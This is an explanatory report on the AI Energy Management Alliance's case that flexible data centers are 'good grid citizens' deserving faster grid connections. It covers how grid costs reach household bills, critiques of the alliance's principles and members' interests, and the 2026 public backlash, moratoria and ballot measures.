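# Can AI data centers be "good citizens" of the power grid? The AI Energy Management Alliance's case, the backlash over electricity prices, and the replies

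## The alliance and the electricity system it wants to change

The AI Energy Management Alliance (AEMA), launched on 16 September 2026, is a US trade group for companies that build, equip or power data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings of computers that run artificial intelligence. AEMA argues that a flexible data center, one that can draw less power from the grid on request by shifting computing, using batteries or running its own generation, is a "good grid citizen". It says such a data center protects its neighbors' bills and the reliability of their supply, and should get a faster grid connection in return.

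Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia founded the alliance. Emerald AI is a startup whose software slows or moves computing jobs when the grid is short of power, Google runs data centers across the country, and Nvidia designs the chips inside many of them. Frank Lacey, who has worked in energy policy for years, is executive director. The Next Web article *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) takes the rest of the membership from the launch announcement, which names 18 launch partners.

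Anthropic is the AI lab among them, and National Grid is the clearest example of a utility. Constellation, NRG and RWE produce power. AES both runs utilities and produces power, so press accounts classify it as either. Eight partners sell equipment, software or services for managing electricity. Fluence makes large batteries, and Calibrant Energy installs energy systems at customers' sites, including battery storage for a large data center customer, according to POWER's *Calibrant Energy Secures $145 Million in Project Financing* (2026). Voltus runs a virtual power plant, a pool of many customers' batteries and adjustable equipment that it controls as if it were one power station. Nexithon Technologies' *Voltus raised $225M one day before FERC closed PJM's data-center fast lane* (2026) put the pool at 8.5 gigawatts. Cleantech Group's *Bending the Limits for Compute* describes Verrus as a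 developer of flexible data centers. Camus, Encoord, GridUnity and Splight write software for grids. The remaining four are the chipmaker Analog Devices, the investor Generate Capital, the policy group ClearPath, and PassKey.

That makes 21 organizations, though few accounts of the launch give that number. Sivaram (2026), Emerald AI's founder and chief executive, counted 18 member companies in *Data centers can be good citizens*, which is the number of launch partners without the founders. Nexithon Technologies' *The fastest way to connect a data centre* (2026) also counted 18 but included Google and Nvidia, which contradicts the announcement's list. Harder (2026) gave 20 in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*, for Axios. Her article names only some of the members, so it is unclear which one the count omits.

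Several members had business ties before the launch. Nvidia invested in Emerald AI's first funding round, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also invested personally, according to Axios' *Nvidia stakes new startup that flips script on data center power* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's venture arm invested again in March 2026. That same month, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it and Emerald AI were working on flexible data centers with power companies including AES and Constellation. Emerald AI, Fluence, Voltus and Calibrant all sell products or services that data centers would need more of if flexibility got them connected to the grid faster. The members include no ratepayer advocates, which are state offices or non-profit groups that represent household and small-business electricity customers before regulators.

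### The alliance of 2014

AEMA is technically a relaunch of a group with the same initials, the Advanced Energy Management Alliance. That group began in 2014 as the trade association for demand response companies, which pay factories, shops and offices to use less power when supply is tight. By 2026 it had become largely inactive, Emerald AI's chief executive told reporters on a call that Harder covered. Lacey is the main link between the two groups. He was vice chair of the original while working for Comverge, a demand response company that helped set it up, along with EnerNOC and Johnson Controls. Walmart was a founding member on the customer side.

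Its strategic counsel was Jon Wellinghoff, who had just stepped down as chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates US wholesale power markets and interstate transmission. The business he was advising was already large. According to FERC (2020), demand response could have cut peak use in the regional wholesale markets by 28,503 megawatts in 2013, roughly the output of 28 big nuclear reactors.

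It was a little unclear, even at the time, how far the 2014 group meant to lobby. Greentech Media's *Jon Wellinghoff Joins Forces With Demand Response Heavyweights for New Advocacy Group* described a more targeted approach to lobbying than that of the two existing associations, whose legal form confined them to educational work. But the group's executive director, Katherine Hamilton, told Utility Dive that it would not lobby and would instead pursue "advocacy on regulatory issues" before FERC, grid operators and the states. The new AEMA is less reluctant to do what amounts to lobbying. Sivaram promised to press its case "in state capitals and in Washington".

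The larger change is that power producers have gone from opponents to members. In 2014, Wood's *Wellinghoff to Advise New Demand Response Trade Association* reported that Wellinghoff expected them to resist demand response because it would cut into their profits, and that the founding companies were already fighting utilities and generators over program costs before Pennsylvania's utility commission. Within two months, the group's members also included the aluminum maker Alcoa and ELCON, an association of industrial electricity users, according to Advanced Energy Management Alliance's *Demand Response Exceeds Expectations in Texas During January Grid Emergency* (2014). In 2026, the alliance includes four power producers, and the electricity customers it speaks for are data centers.

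### Why planners build for the peak

Many organizations built and run the US grid. Power plants make the electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it across regions, and low-voltage distribution lines deliver it locally. About 3,000 utilities own parts of this system. Investor-owned companies serve roughly seven in ten customers, and city-owned utilities and cooperatives serve most of the rest. Regional grid operators cover areas that use about two thirds of the country's electricity. They decide minute by minute which plants run and plan the large transmission lines, but they don't own the plants or the lines. The largest operator, PJM, covers 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C.

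Power plants have to generate most electricity at the moment customers use it, because batteries and reservoirs can store only a small part of what customers need. Planners therefore build for peak demand, the highest total power use on the system, and add a reserve in case plants break down. Abraham Silverman, a former general counsel of New Jersey's utility board who is not part of the alliance, said in Heatmap News' *AI Heavyweights Team Up to Promote Demand Flexibility* (2026) that the extra transmission line is needed for the hottest or coldest day of the year.

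The rest of the time, much of the equipment is partly idle. System utilization measures this by dividing the energy delivered over a period by the energy the system could have delivered. A system able to supply 2,000 megawatts could deliver 17.5 million megawatt-hours in a year. If customers use half of that, utilization is 50%, the national average that Sivaram gives. Not all of the other half is available, because plants must shut down for repairs and some capacity is kept in reserve to cover failures.

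### How costs become rates

A utility usually has a monopoly on the wires in its area, so a public body has to set its prices. For an investor-owned utility that body is the state utility commission. The utility opens a rate case and presents its costs, and the commission approves a yearly total, the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

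The rate base is the value of the utility's plant and lines, less the depreciation customers have already paid for. The utility's return is a percentage of the rate base, so it earns more when it builds more, as long as the commission accepts the spending.

The commission then divides the total among classes of customer, such as households, small businesses and large industry. A common method splits fuel costs by energy used, the cost of plants and lines by each class's share of peak demand, and the cost of meters and billing by the number of customers. Finally, the commission turns each class's share into prices. Households pay mostly per kilowatt-hour, while large customers also pay a demand charge based on their highest draw in the month. Each of these steps involves judgment, and lawyers and economists argue over all of them because a different method raises one class's bills and lowers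 another's. A cost shift occurs when one group of customers pays a cost that another group caused.

Customers pay for capacity, the ability to supply power at peak demand, in two different ways. In much of the Southeast and West, the utility owns its power plants. It forecasts demand, asks the commission for permission to build, and recovers the cost through the rate base over decades. In most of PJM's territory, independent companies such as Constellation and NRG own the plants, and PJM holds a capacity auction to buy commitments to supply power in a future year. Every plant that clears in the same area earns the same price, whatever its costs, and PJM passes the cost of the auction to the utilities and retail suppliers that serve customers.

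### Who decides what

| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| FERC | Wholesale market rules, interstate transmission rates, and the rules of six regional grid operators |
| State utility commission | Retail rates of investor-owned utilities, which of their costs customers must cover, and, where utilities own plants, which new ones they may build |
| City council or cooperative board | Rates of most city-owned and cooperative utilities |
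| Regional grid operator | Regional demand forecasts, transmission plans and (in PJM and some other regions) capacity auctions, under rules that FERC approves |
| Local government | Zoning and building permits |

Ratepayer advocates have no decision-making power, but they file testimony in rate cases, question the utility's witnesses, negotiate settlements and appeal to the courts. Similarly, the market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reviews PJM's markets and can complain to FERC, which rules on the complaint.

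The division of authority between federal and state regulators affects household bills, because a state commission generally has to let utilities pass on wholesale and transmission charges that FERC has approved. Bills can therefore rise even when the commission is strict about the costs it does control. Texas is the main exception, since its grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

Interconnection, the process of studying and building a new customer's connection to the grid, has traditionally been left to utilities and states, but federal regulators are now becoming more involved. In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or rewrite their rules for large customers within 60 days, according to Nexithon Technologies.

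### One data center, from application to first bill

Suppose a developer wants to build a 100-megawatt data center in PJM's territory, in a state where the local utility owns only wires. The utility's peak demand is 1,900 megawatts and its customers pay $200 million a year for transmission. All figures in this example are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The developer applies, puts down a deposit and pays for a study. Developers often approach several utilities about the same project, so the utility has to judge whether this one is real. If it thinks so, it adds the project's demand, say 100 megawatts, to its forecast. PJM uses such forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy, so a data center can raise its neighbors' bills before construction begins. If the region buys 100,000 megawatts at $100 per megawatt-day, and the extra 100 megawatts raises the price to $101, existing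 customers together owe $36.5 million more for that year, unless they had fixed their price by contract. The data center's own capacity bill is about $3.7 million. The auction result stands even if the data center opens late. Economists defend the higher price because it encourages companies to build new plants, which is reasonable if they can build them in time. PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 to $333.44 in four years, according to Nexithon Technologies.

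Engineers then study the connection by modeling the network at its peak, with the data center drawing all 100 megawatts and an important line or transformer out of service. If something overloads, the utility has to upgrade it before it can promise full service. In *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, Nvidia's statement on the launch, Parker (2026) complains that the process assumes flat demand. AEMA wants engineers to count on curtailment, a reduction in a customer's grid power use, during the few hours when the network is that strained. This could save considerable time, since a new transmission line can take up to ten years, according to Energy Central's *Unlocking AI Potential with Data Center Flexibility*. Sivaram's figure of a decade or more for a connection fits a site that needs such a line, but a site beside a substation with spare capacity would wait far less.

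The developer normally pays for the substation and the short line that serve only its own site. The cost of an upgrade deeper in the network is usually added to the shared transmission costs, which is the second place where neighbors may end up paying more. Suppose an upgrade raises those costs from $200 million to $210 million a year, and the utility divides them by share of peak demand. The data center accounts for 100 of the 2,000 megawatts, so it pays 5%, or $10.5 million. Everyone else pays $199.5 million, half a million less than before. If the upgrade instead costs $20 million a year, the data center pays $11 million and everyone else pays $209 million, which is $9 million more than before. Under the same rule for dividing costs, everyone else pays more if the upgrade costs more than the data center contributes to the shared total.

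Customers far outside the local utility's area can also pay some of the cost. PJM spreads half the cost of its largest new lines across its whole region in proportion to peak demand, so a household two states away may pay a little toward a line that a data center made necessary. According to Parker, one of AEMA's principles is that interconnection costs should reflect a customer's actual impact on the system and benefits such as avoided upgrades, which could mean a smaller share for a flexible data center.

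Another risk is that the utility builds the $10-million-a-year upgrade and the developer then cancels, or finds that its computers need only 60 megawatts. At 60 megawatts, the data center's share falls to about 3%, and the other customers pay $203.6 million, which is more than if it had never applied. If the developer cancels, they pay the full $210 million. Large-load tariffs, which are published rules and prices for very large customers, usually include minimum payments and contract lengths for this reason.

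Once the data center opens, it runs at 80% of its maximum on average and uses about 58,400 megawatt-hours in its first month, as much as some 65,000 homes. Its first bill includes charges for energy, capacity, transmission and the utility's local costs. If the state approved a discounted rate to attract the project, and that rate does not cover the cost of serving it, other customers make up the difference in the next rate case. The data center can also raise the price of energy itself. PJM runs the cheapest available plants first, and the last plant needed generally sets the price for all of them. A large new load that runs day and night brings more expensive plants into use more often, and neighbors pay the higher price too.

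In February 2026, seven months before it became a launch partner, Anthropic made a pledge that covers two of these routes. It would pay for the grid upgrades that connect its data centers, and where it could not bring enough new generation, it would "estimate and cover" the effect of its demand on prices, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026). The second promise is much harder to check because, while upgrades have invoices, measuring the effect on prices requires estimating what they would have been without the data center.

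If the developer had chosen a state where the utility owns its plants, there would be no capacity auction price for the data center to affect. The utility might instead ask its commission to approve a new gas plant, which customers would pay for through the rate base for 30 years or more. If the data center signed a 15-year contract and then left, the utility would have to find another buyer for the power or ask its remaining customers to cover what was still owed on the plant.

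## What the "good citizen" argument says

On the day of the launch, Sivaram made the alliance's case in an article for Fortune, addressed to governors, regulators and federal officials. Sivaram doesn't number his premises, but there are five:

1. A few hours of peak demand each year force utilities to make their costliest upgrades.
2. Data centers can cut the power they draw from the grid in those hours.
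3. When they do, the grid's fixed costs spread over more electricity, which holds down other customers' rates.
4. The cuts also lower the risk of blackouts.
5. Data centers that commit to this should therefore get faster and larger grid connections.

The claim about peak hours follows from the way planners build the grid, and power producers in the alliance share it. Blum (2026), in *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass*, quoted Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez: "We don't have a supply problem; we have a peak problem." His statement is too strong if applied to all costs, because a data center needs its own substation and a great deal of energy regardless of what it does on the hottest afternoon. The critical hours also vary by place, and a line serving a cluster of data centers may be near its limit on a mild night when the wider region has power to spare.

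The argument holds that a data center can lower rates in two ways. If it stays off the grid at peak demand, the utility can avoid an upgrade. Its payments for power in all other hours also help cover the cost of existing lines and plants. Sivaram relies on both mechanisms and cites an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that each 10% gain in utilization lowers rates by about 3.4%.

How much the avoided upgrade is worth to the neighbors depends on what the flexible data center is compared with. It is cheaper for them than one that never cuts its power. Compared with no data center, though, the avoided upgrade saves them nothing, because nobody would have needed it. In that case, they benefit financially only if the data center pays more than it adds to the utility's costs, or if it supplies power to the grid at peak demand. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Google and Emerald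 AI launch flexible data center consortium* that batteries could supply that power. A grid planner who expects the data center to be built anyway will compare it with an inflexible one, but residents at a zoning hearing can still refuse it, so they will compare it with having no data center.

Two days after the launch, Greenbaum (2026) replied directly in *Nvidia And Google Form AI Energy Management Alliance* and raised a related worry. If flexibility makes data centers easier and cheaper to connect, companies may build many more of them, and bills may not fall. Sivaram wants the extra building, since he estimates that the existing grid has room for 100 gigawatts of flexible data centers. Even if all of them cut their power use when demand peaks, they would still buy energy at other hours, which can raise the price for everyone.

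The Fortune article is mostly about cost and speed and gives less attention to blackouts. The blackout risk it describes is a shortage at peak demand, which using less power does relieve. Sivaram had described another risk that summer in a Utility Dive op-ed written with an Nvidia vice president and the founders of two energy companies. Baglino, Troy and colleagues recount how a transmission line failed in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026 and about 3,100 megawatts of demand vanished within seconds as data centers switched to backup power. PJM reported no effect on the reliability of the wider system. Such a sudden drop in demand is dangerous because power plants briefly produce more than customers use. Software that pauses computing on hot afternoons does not prevent this, so the data center needs equipment that keeps it connected while the voltage dips.

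### Why speed should be the reward

Sivaram writes that data centers which support their communities "should be rewarded with faster access to power". This could mean two things. One is that a data center gets connected sooner because it needs less from the grid. Suppose the only obstacle to a connection is a line that would overload for 40 hours a year. If the data center commits to staying off the grid in those hours, the utility can connect it without first building a new line. The connection can also be larger, since a line with 60 megawatts to spare in its worst hours could serve a 100-megawatt site that drops to 60 when asked. Nobody else has to wait longer, so the speed is hardly a reward.

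Alternatively, the utility could move flexible data centers ahead of other applicants, and a factory that applied earlier might wait longer. Blum compared Emerald AI's offer to Disney's FastPass, which let visitors skip the line for a ride. Sivaram said the company calls it "flexible-load fast track". Moving ahead of other customers needs a much stronger justification than not needing to wait in line at all, and the alliance's case would be clearer if it distinguished between the two.

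Regulators could also pay data centers to cut their power use, as grid operators have paid factories and shops for years, or require every large new customer to be flexible. Six months before the alliance's launch, FERC commissioner Judy Chang said in E&E News' *How Big Tech and Big Power are locking arms* that the "price signals clearly are not enough" to drive investment in demand response. For a developer whose chips sit idle without power, connecting two years earlier is probably worth far more than any payment for a few hours of curtailment. That explains why the alliance asks for faster connections, but it also gives regulators reason to ask for a lot in return.

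### The published principles

Nvidia's head of sustainability, Josh Parker, published the alliance's principles on the same day as Sivaram's article. The first is technology neutrality. Parker wants regulators to judge the service a data center delivers, including how quickly, how long and how predictably it responds, and how it behaves in an emergency. He would let the operator choose whether to use software, batteries or generators.

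Another principle is to define a data center's obligations before it connects. These cover curtailment, emergency response, and "ride-through", which means staying connected during brief disturbances such as the one in Virginia. A utility has most of its bargaining power before the connection, because afterwards it has little left to offer an operator in exchange for new duties.

Parker also calls for standard technical requirements, performance metrics and data sharing. Without a standard metric, the same promise can mean different cuts. Suppose a data center has a contract for 100 megawatts, usually draws 80, and promises a 25% cut. It would drop to 75 megawatts if the cut is measured from the contract, only 5 below its usual draw, but to 60 if the cut is measured from its usual draw. EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund, already has a framework for data center flexibility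 with aims similar to the alliance's. EPRI's *An Open Letter to the Power and Digital Infrastructure Industries* describes the framework as technology-neutral, with clear expectations for both data centers and grids.

The principle that interconnection costs should reflect a customer's actual effects on the system would give a data center credit for an upgrade it allows the utility to avoid. As with Anthropic's promise about prices, someone would have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the developer would gain from a high estimate of the avoided cost.

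On the press call before the launch, Sivaram added that data centers should qualify for faster or larger connections only if their flexibility is "verifiable and enforceable", Harder reported. Parker's text has "credible and verifiable" instead and names no penalty for a data center that fails to cut its power use. The difference could matter a lot during a heat wave, because a meter can verify that a data center kept running, but getting it to stop would take a penalty or a switch under the utility's control. The penalty would have to be large, since an hour of AI computing can be worth many times the cost of the electricity it uses.

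It is also unclear who would verify the commitments. Google's contract with Indiana Michigan Power, which predates the alliance, commits one of Google's data centers to reduce its power use on request. The public filings omit how much power Google will cut, for how long, from what date and for what compensation, according to E&E News' *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*, though the utility presumably knows all four. Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer and environmental group, planned to intervene in the case to press for more transparency. A contract like this one may count as "verifiable" if only the utility needs to be able to check it, but it does not if customers must be able to check whether they got a fair bargain.

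### Three meanings of "good citizen"

People may take "good citizen" to mean a data center that helps the grid when demand peaks, one that pays every cost it causes, or one that is a tolerable neighbor. A data center can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

The alliance promises to help when demand peaks, and nearly all of its detail is about this. Baglino and colleagues offer a somewhat broader definition with three duties: do no harm to the grid, be flexible when it is under stress, and add to it by helping to bring new power plants, storage and transmission into service. The third duty goes beyond anything in Parker's principles, but even this version contains no duty to pay in full. The four executives say that data centers built their way can lower other people's bills, but this is a prediction and would not bind an operator to anything.

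The alliance's promise on paying costs is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers interconnection, which would include the line and the substation. It does not address the effect of new demand on capacity or energy prices, discounted rates, or equipment that a utility builds for a data center that never opens. Governors in PJM's territory raised this last risk in a letter that The Real Deal (2026) covered in April. They were worried about "stranded" costs from projects that fail to materialize or use less power than forecast. Flexibility can reduce that risk if it means the utility builds less, but it can't recover money the utility has already spent.

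Some members make their own promises about costs. Under the heading "We pay our own way" in *Powering our data centers*, Google says that it pays for all the electricity it uses and contributes to shared grid infrastructure. That contribution could be less than the full cost. Google has also negotiated special tariffs in Minnesota and Nevada that protect households from rising energy costs, according to Trellis (2026). Anthropic's pledge to cover its effect on prices goes further than the alliance's principles or Google's heading.

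Others had already combined the two ideas, so the alliance could have done so too. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) pairs flexible connections with "bring-your-own capacity", in which the data center supplies new capacity for the demand it adds. The report presents this as a way to connect data centers sooner and ensure that they cover the extra costs. Members of Google's energy team and an Emerald AI employee gave input on it. The Duke University policy brief *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers* also treats faster connection and the protection of other customers as one problem for state regulators. AEMA has made flexibility the condition for a fast connection and left the question of payment to others, but it would be unfair to infer from this that it opposes full payment.

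That choice may be a problem with the public. Harder reported that in a poll released on the day of the launch, 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans supported requiring developers to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need. The question was about who pays, while AEMA's main offer is about when data centers use power.

The principles don't cover a data center's effects on its neighbors, such as noise, water, air pollution and land use. Technology neutrality can also work against those neighbors, because an on-site gas turbine may relieve the grid as well as a battery does, and Parker's performance measures don't include exhaust emissions. Elon Musk's xAI, which is not one of the alliance's launch members, is a severe example. In a July 2026 post for Techdirt, Bode described a lawsuit by civil rights and environmental groups over 57 gas turbines that power xAI's data centers near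 Memphis. The groups say that xAI lacked the necessary permits and that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. A data center that ran turbines only at peak demand would emit far less, though often on hot, sunny days, when smog forms most easily.

A few weeks before the launch, Garimella (2026), a researcher who studies data centers, counted at least six separate grievances in the backlash. *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* argues that they need different remedies, and that much of the opposition comes down to distrust and doubt about what AI is worth to the people who live nearby. Reducing the strain that data centers put on the grid would not address that distrust or doubt.

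### A flexible data center that underpays

Suppose the 100-megawatt data center from the earlier example cuts its power use every time the utility asks, so the utility needs no upgrade to serve it. Serving it still costs $40 million a year, mostly for energy and the local substation, and the state has approved a discounted rate that brings in only $36 million. At the next rate case, the other customers start paying the missing $4 million. They would be better off with no data center, though an inflexible one on the same discount would be worse for them because they might also have to pay for part of an upgrade.

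This data center passes the alliance's main test for a good grid citizen and has earned its fast connection by that standard, but it also shifts costs onto other customers. The cost shift comes from the rate it pays, which a test of flexibility doesn't examine, so a regulator could approve the connection without considering the rate alongside the flexibility.

There is a less obvious version with no discount. The utility in the example recovers $200 million a year in transmission costs according to each customer's share of peak demand, and its existing customers account for 1,900 megawatts. Assume again that no upgrade is necessary:

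| Data center's draw at the peak | Data center pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | $10 million | $190 million |
| 50 megawatts | $5.1 million | $194.9 million |
| 0 megawatts | nothing | $200 million |

The more flexible the data center is, the less it pays toward the transmission lines, and if it pays nothing, its neighbors pay exactly what they paid before it came. Whether it underpays is debatable. It caused no new transmission costs, so on a strict reading of "pay for what you cause" it owes nothing, but it uses the lines for almost the whole year. Either way, flexible data centers can hold down other people's rates only if they pay more than the costs they cause, and under this rule a perfectly flexible one pays nothing for transmission. A state commission could fix this with a minimum payment or a charge on every kilowatt-hour, so the alliance's argument depends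 on rate design at least as much as on flexibility.

### How the case persuades

Sivaram opens by recalling that, two years earlier, the president of a large public power utility complained to him that data centers all wanted electricity immediately, from an expensive grid built to guarantee it around the clock, and that utilities and communities had to serve as "foot soldiers" of the AI buildout. Sivaram's response was that data centers could be foot soldiers too. The opening is effective because it starts with the grievance of someone on the other side, but flexibility answers only part of that grievance. Flexible data centers give up the guarantee of power around the clock, but the alliance is still asking for them to be connected immediately.

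Parker called flexibility a "win-win-win solution" on the press call. Harder summarized the three wins as lower electricity prices, calmer neighbors and more AI infrastructure. The savings may well be large enough for everyone to gain, but the phrase makes it easy to overlook the negotiation over how to divide them. If avoiding an upgrade saves $10 million a year, every dollar of that credited to the data center is a dollar that other customers don't receive.

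The Fortune article mentions competition with China twice, as a benefit of connecting flexible data centers quickly and as a reason to worry about long waits. This argument is likely to appeal more to federal officials than to a county board. It is an incomplete case for the alliance's proposal because it would equally support quickly connecting a data center that never reduced its power use, if the grid could serve one.

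The technique used to be justified as a way to use more clean energy. Sivaram told Blum that the idea grew out of research for his book on solar energy, in which he described how Microsoft moved computing between sites to follow clean power. Google also shifted work to the night to use more wind energy. E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* reports that supporters still expect flexible data centers to help clean energy in the long run, but federal climate policy has since collapsed under President Trump. That makes affordability a more useful argument, and it changes the measure of success from lower emissions to lower bills for other people.

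It isn't clear that the new pitch is working. Two months after the launch, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that Silicon Valley's public case for AI had missed the mark, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers* (2026). OpenAI was not a launch member of AEMA, and Altman was talking about the whole industry. Sivaram admitted to Harder that flexible data centers are "a wonky topic".

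### What the founders sell

Sivaram's company would gain directly from the policy he recommends, as his Fortune byline makes fairly clear. Its product, Emerald Conductor, sorts computing jobs by how much delay each customer will accept. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the company's valuation at roughly $250 million in February. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that by late August, three weeks before the launch, the company had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion.

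Under technology neutrality, a developer could buy batteries instead of Emerald AI's software. This is a smaller concession for the company than it seems, because its software, Conductor, also coordinates batteries and generators on the site.

Nvidia has a stake in Emerald AI, but its bigger interest is in selling chips. AEMA says that power has overtaken capital and chips as the main limit on building data centers in the US, Stan reported, so each new grid connection is a potential sale for Nvidia. Nvidia also sells its own tool for managing a data center's power, DSX Flex, and its head of energy, Marc Spieler, told Blum that the company was excited to "commercialize" Emerald AI's approach. Google mainly needs connections for its own data centers, and it already has about a gigawatt of demand that it can reduce under contracts with utilities. It also buys flexibility from Voltus, which sells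 capacity from homes and batteries to large users, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Electricity is now the constraint’*.

Some launch partners also have ties to one another. RWE invested in Emerald AI's August round, and National Grid had already formed a strategic partnership with Emerald AI to demonstrate flexible computing in the UK. These interests help explain why the alliance emphasizes flexibility. Most members gain customers from a rule that rewards it, while some would mostly face added bills if data centers had to pay every cost they cause. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and companies that sell a technology often understand it best.

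The duties of a good citizen match the companies' own products most closely in the Utility Dive op-ed. Baglino and colleagues define good citizenship by three obligations and say that all three come together in "a single architecture that our four companies can offer together". Their example of a transmission project that would help both data centers and households is the Grain Belt Express, which Invenergy is developing. Michael Polsky, one of the four executives, founded Invenergy.

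## What communities object to

On the day AEMA launched, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC, released a national poll on energy and AI. Labow (2026) announced the results in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*. The pollsters interviewed 3,424 adults from 7 to 24 July 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The interviews ended more than seven weeks before the launch, so the answers are not a reaction to the alliance.

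Harder reported that 84% of Americans were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* shows that this figure includes everyone who was at least somewhat concerned, and that 63% were very concerned. It also found that 78% were at least somewhat concerned about water, and the same share about power outages. More than half were very concerned about each.

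When the pollsters asked what the government should do, the most popular policy was requiring data centers to pay for grid upgrades, which 73% favored. Smaller majorities favored requiring clean energy (65%) and limiting the number of new data centers (62%). Since the 73% overall is lower than the 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans mentioned earlier, support must be lower among people who identify with neither party. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, reported for the Associated Press that the parties were further apart on clean energy, which about 8 in 10 Democrats and 56% of Republicans would require.

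Other pollsters asked people about their own area. In May, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* later put opposition to new local data centers at 61%, up 12 points since February and March. The difference between the two surveys doesn't show a decline, because Gallup asked specifically about AI data centers.

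Much of this opposition seems to be conditional. In July, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) offered 2,202 registered voters three views. Only 14% said that communities should simply support data centers, and 29% said that communities should limit them. The largest group, 42%, saw benefits but wanted data centers to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. In October, Semafor's *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that AI companies could weaken support for statewide moratoria by committing to pay the related electricity costs and lessen local environmental impacts. This finding is more encouraging for the industry than for the alliance, whose principles cover only part of the first commitment and none of the second.

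### Blocked projects and moratoria

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 from January to March, worth about $130 billion, which roughly matches the whole of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. Those 45 were equivalent to more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. Data Center Watch also found 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii.

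These totals include both cancelled and delayed projects. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reported a stricter count by Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, which found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion. The drop from 45 projects to 16 is mostly due to the change of definition, so the year-on-year rise in Relae's figures is the more useful comparison.

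According to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, the delays, cancellations and moratoria are real, but construction starts have kept rising. Opponents can win in one town while the national total grows, because a developer who loses one site can often apply somewhere else.

Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and statewide moratorium proposals appeared in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban, according to Data Center Watch. By late summer, New York had paused permits for large data centers, and Texas governor Greg Abbott had ordered an audit and a pause on grid connections. Moratoria make AEMA's goals harder to reach, and the Texas order is especially awkward because it delays the grid connections that the alliance wants regulators to speed up.

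Many local governments have acted before any developer applied. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives several examples from the summer. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new construction for 18 months while officials write land-use and environmental rules. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal but adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities.

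### The November elections

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and took the restrictive side in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026, Ballotpedia). They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In most of the others, they refused to allow or endorse data centers. The one result that went the other way was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial developments.

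The score of 40 to 1 overstates how uniform opinion is, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), published in Newsweek, lists 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois, and several of the Illinois measures were only advisory. But the Ohio results fit with opinion across the state. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before the votes, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

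The issue's effect on the larger races is much harder to judge. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, names several winners who campaigned on it. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". The governors-elect of Georgia, Maine and Texas had all called for construction pauses. Ruddock is a critic of the industry, but she cautions that statewide campaigns rarely turn on one issue, and voters were also worried about grocery and gas prices. Data Center Watch had likewise found "limited evidence" in September that positions on data centers consistently decide elections.

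The election result that matters most for electricity was probably in Georgia. Democrats flipped two seats on the state's five-member Public Service Commission in 2025, after campaigns in which data centers' effect on bills was a major point of dispute. In November 2026 they won a third seat, which gives them control for the first time since 1996. Unlike senators, commissioners vote directly on what large customers pay, so a change in public opinion can affect data centers' rates fairly quickly.

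Ruddock judges that the industry's own political spending achieved little. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was at the center of a network that spent millions on races.

### What residents asked for

Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, supported charter amendments to limit data centers in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten passed. Developers cannot easily negotiate these limits away, because a charter is a city's basic law and changing it generally takes another public vote, whereas a council can rezone a site at an ordinary meeting. Some towns were rejecting an existing project, and others had seen what happened in neighboring towns. Jessica Baker, one of the group's founders, told Ruddock that measures in places such as Sunbury, Pataskala and Granville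 had passed with more than 70% of the vote.

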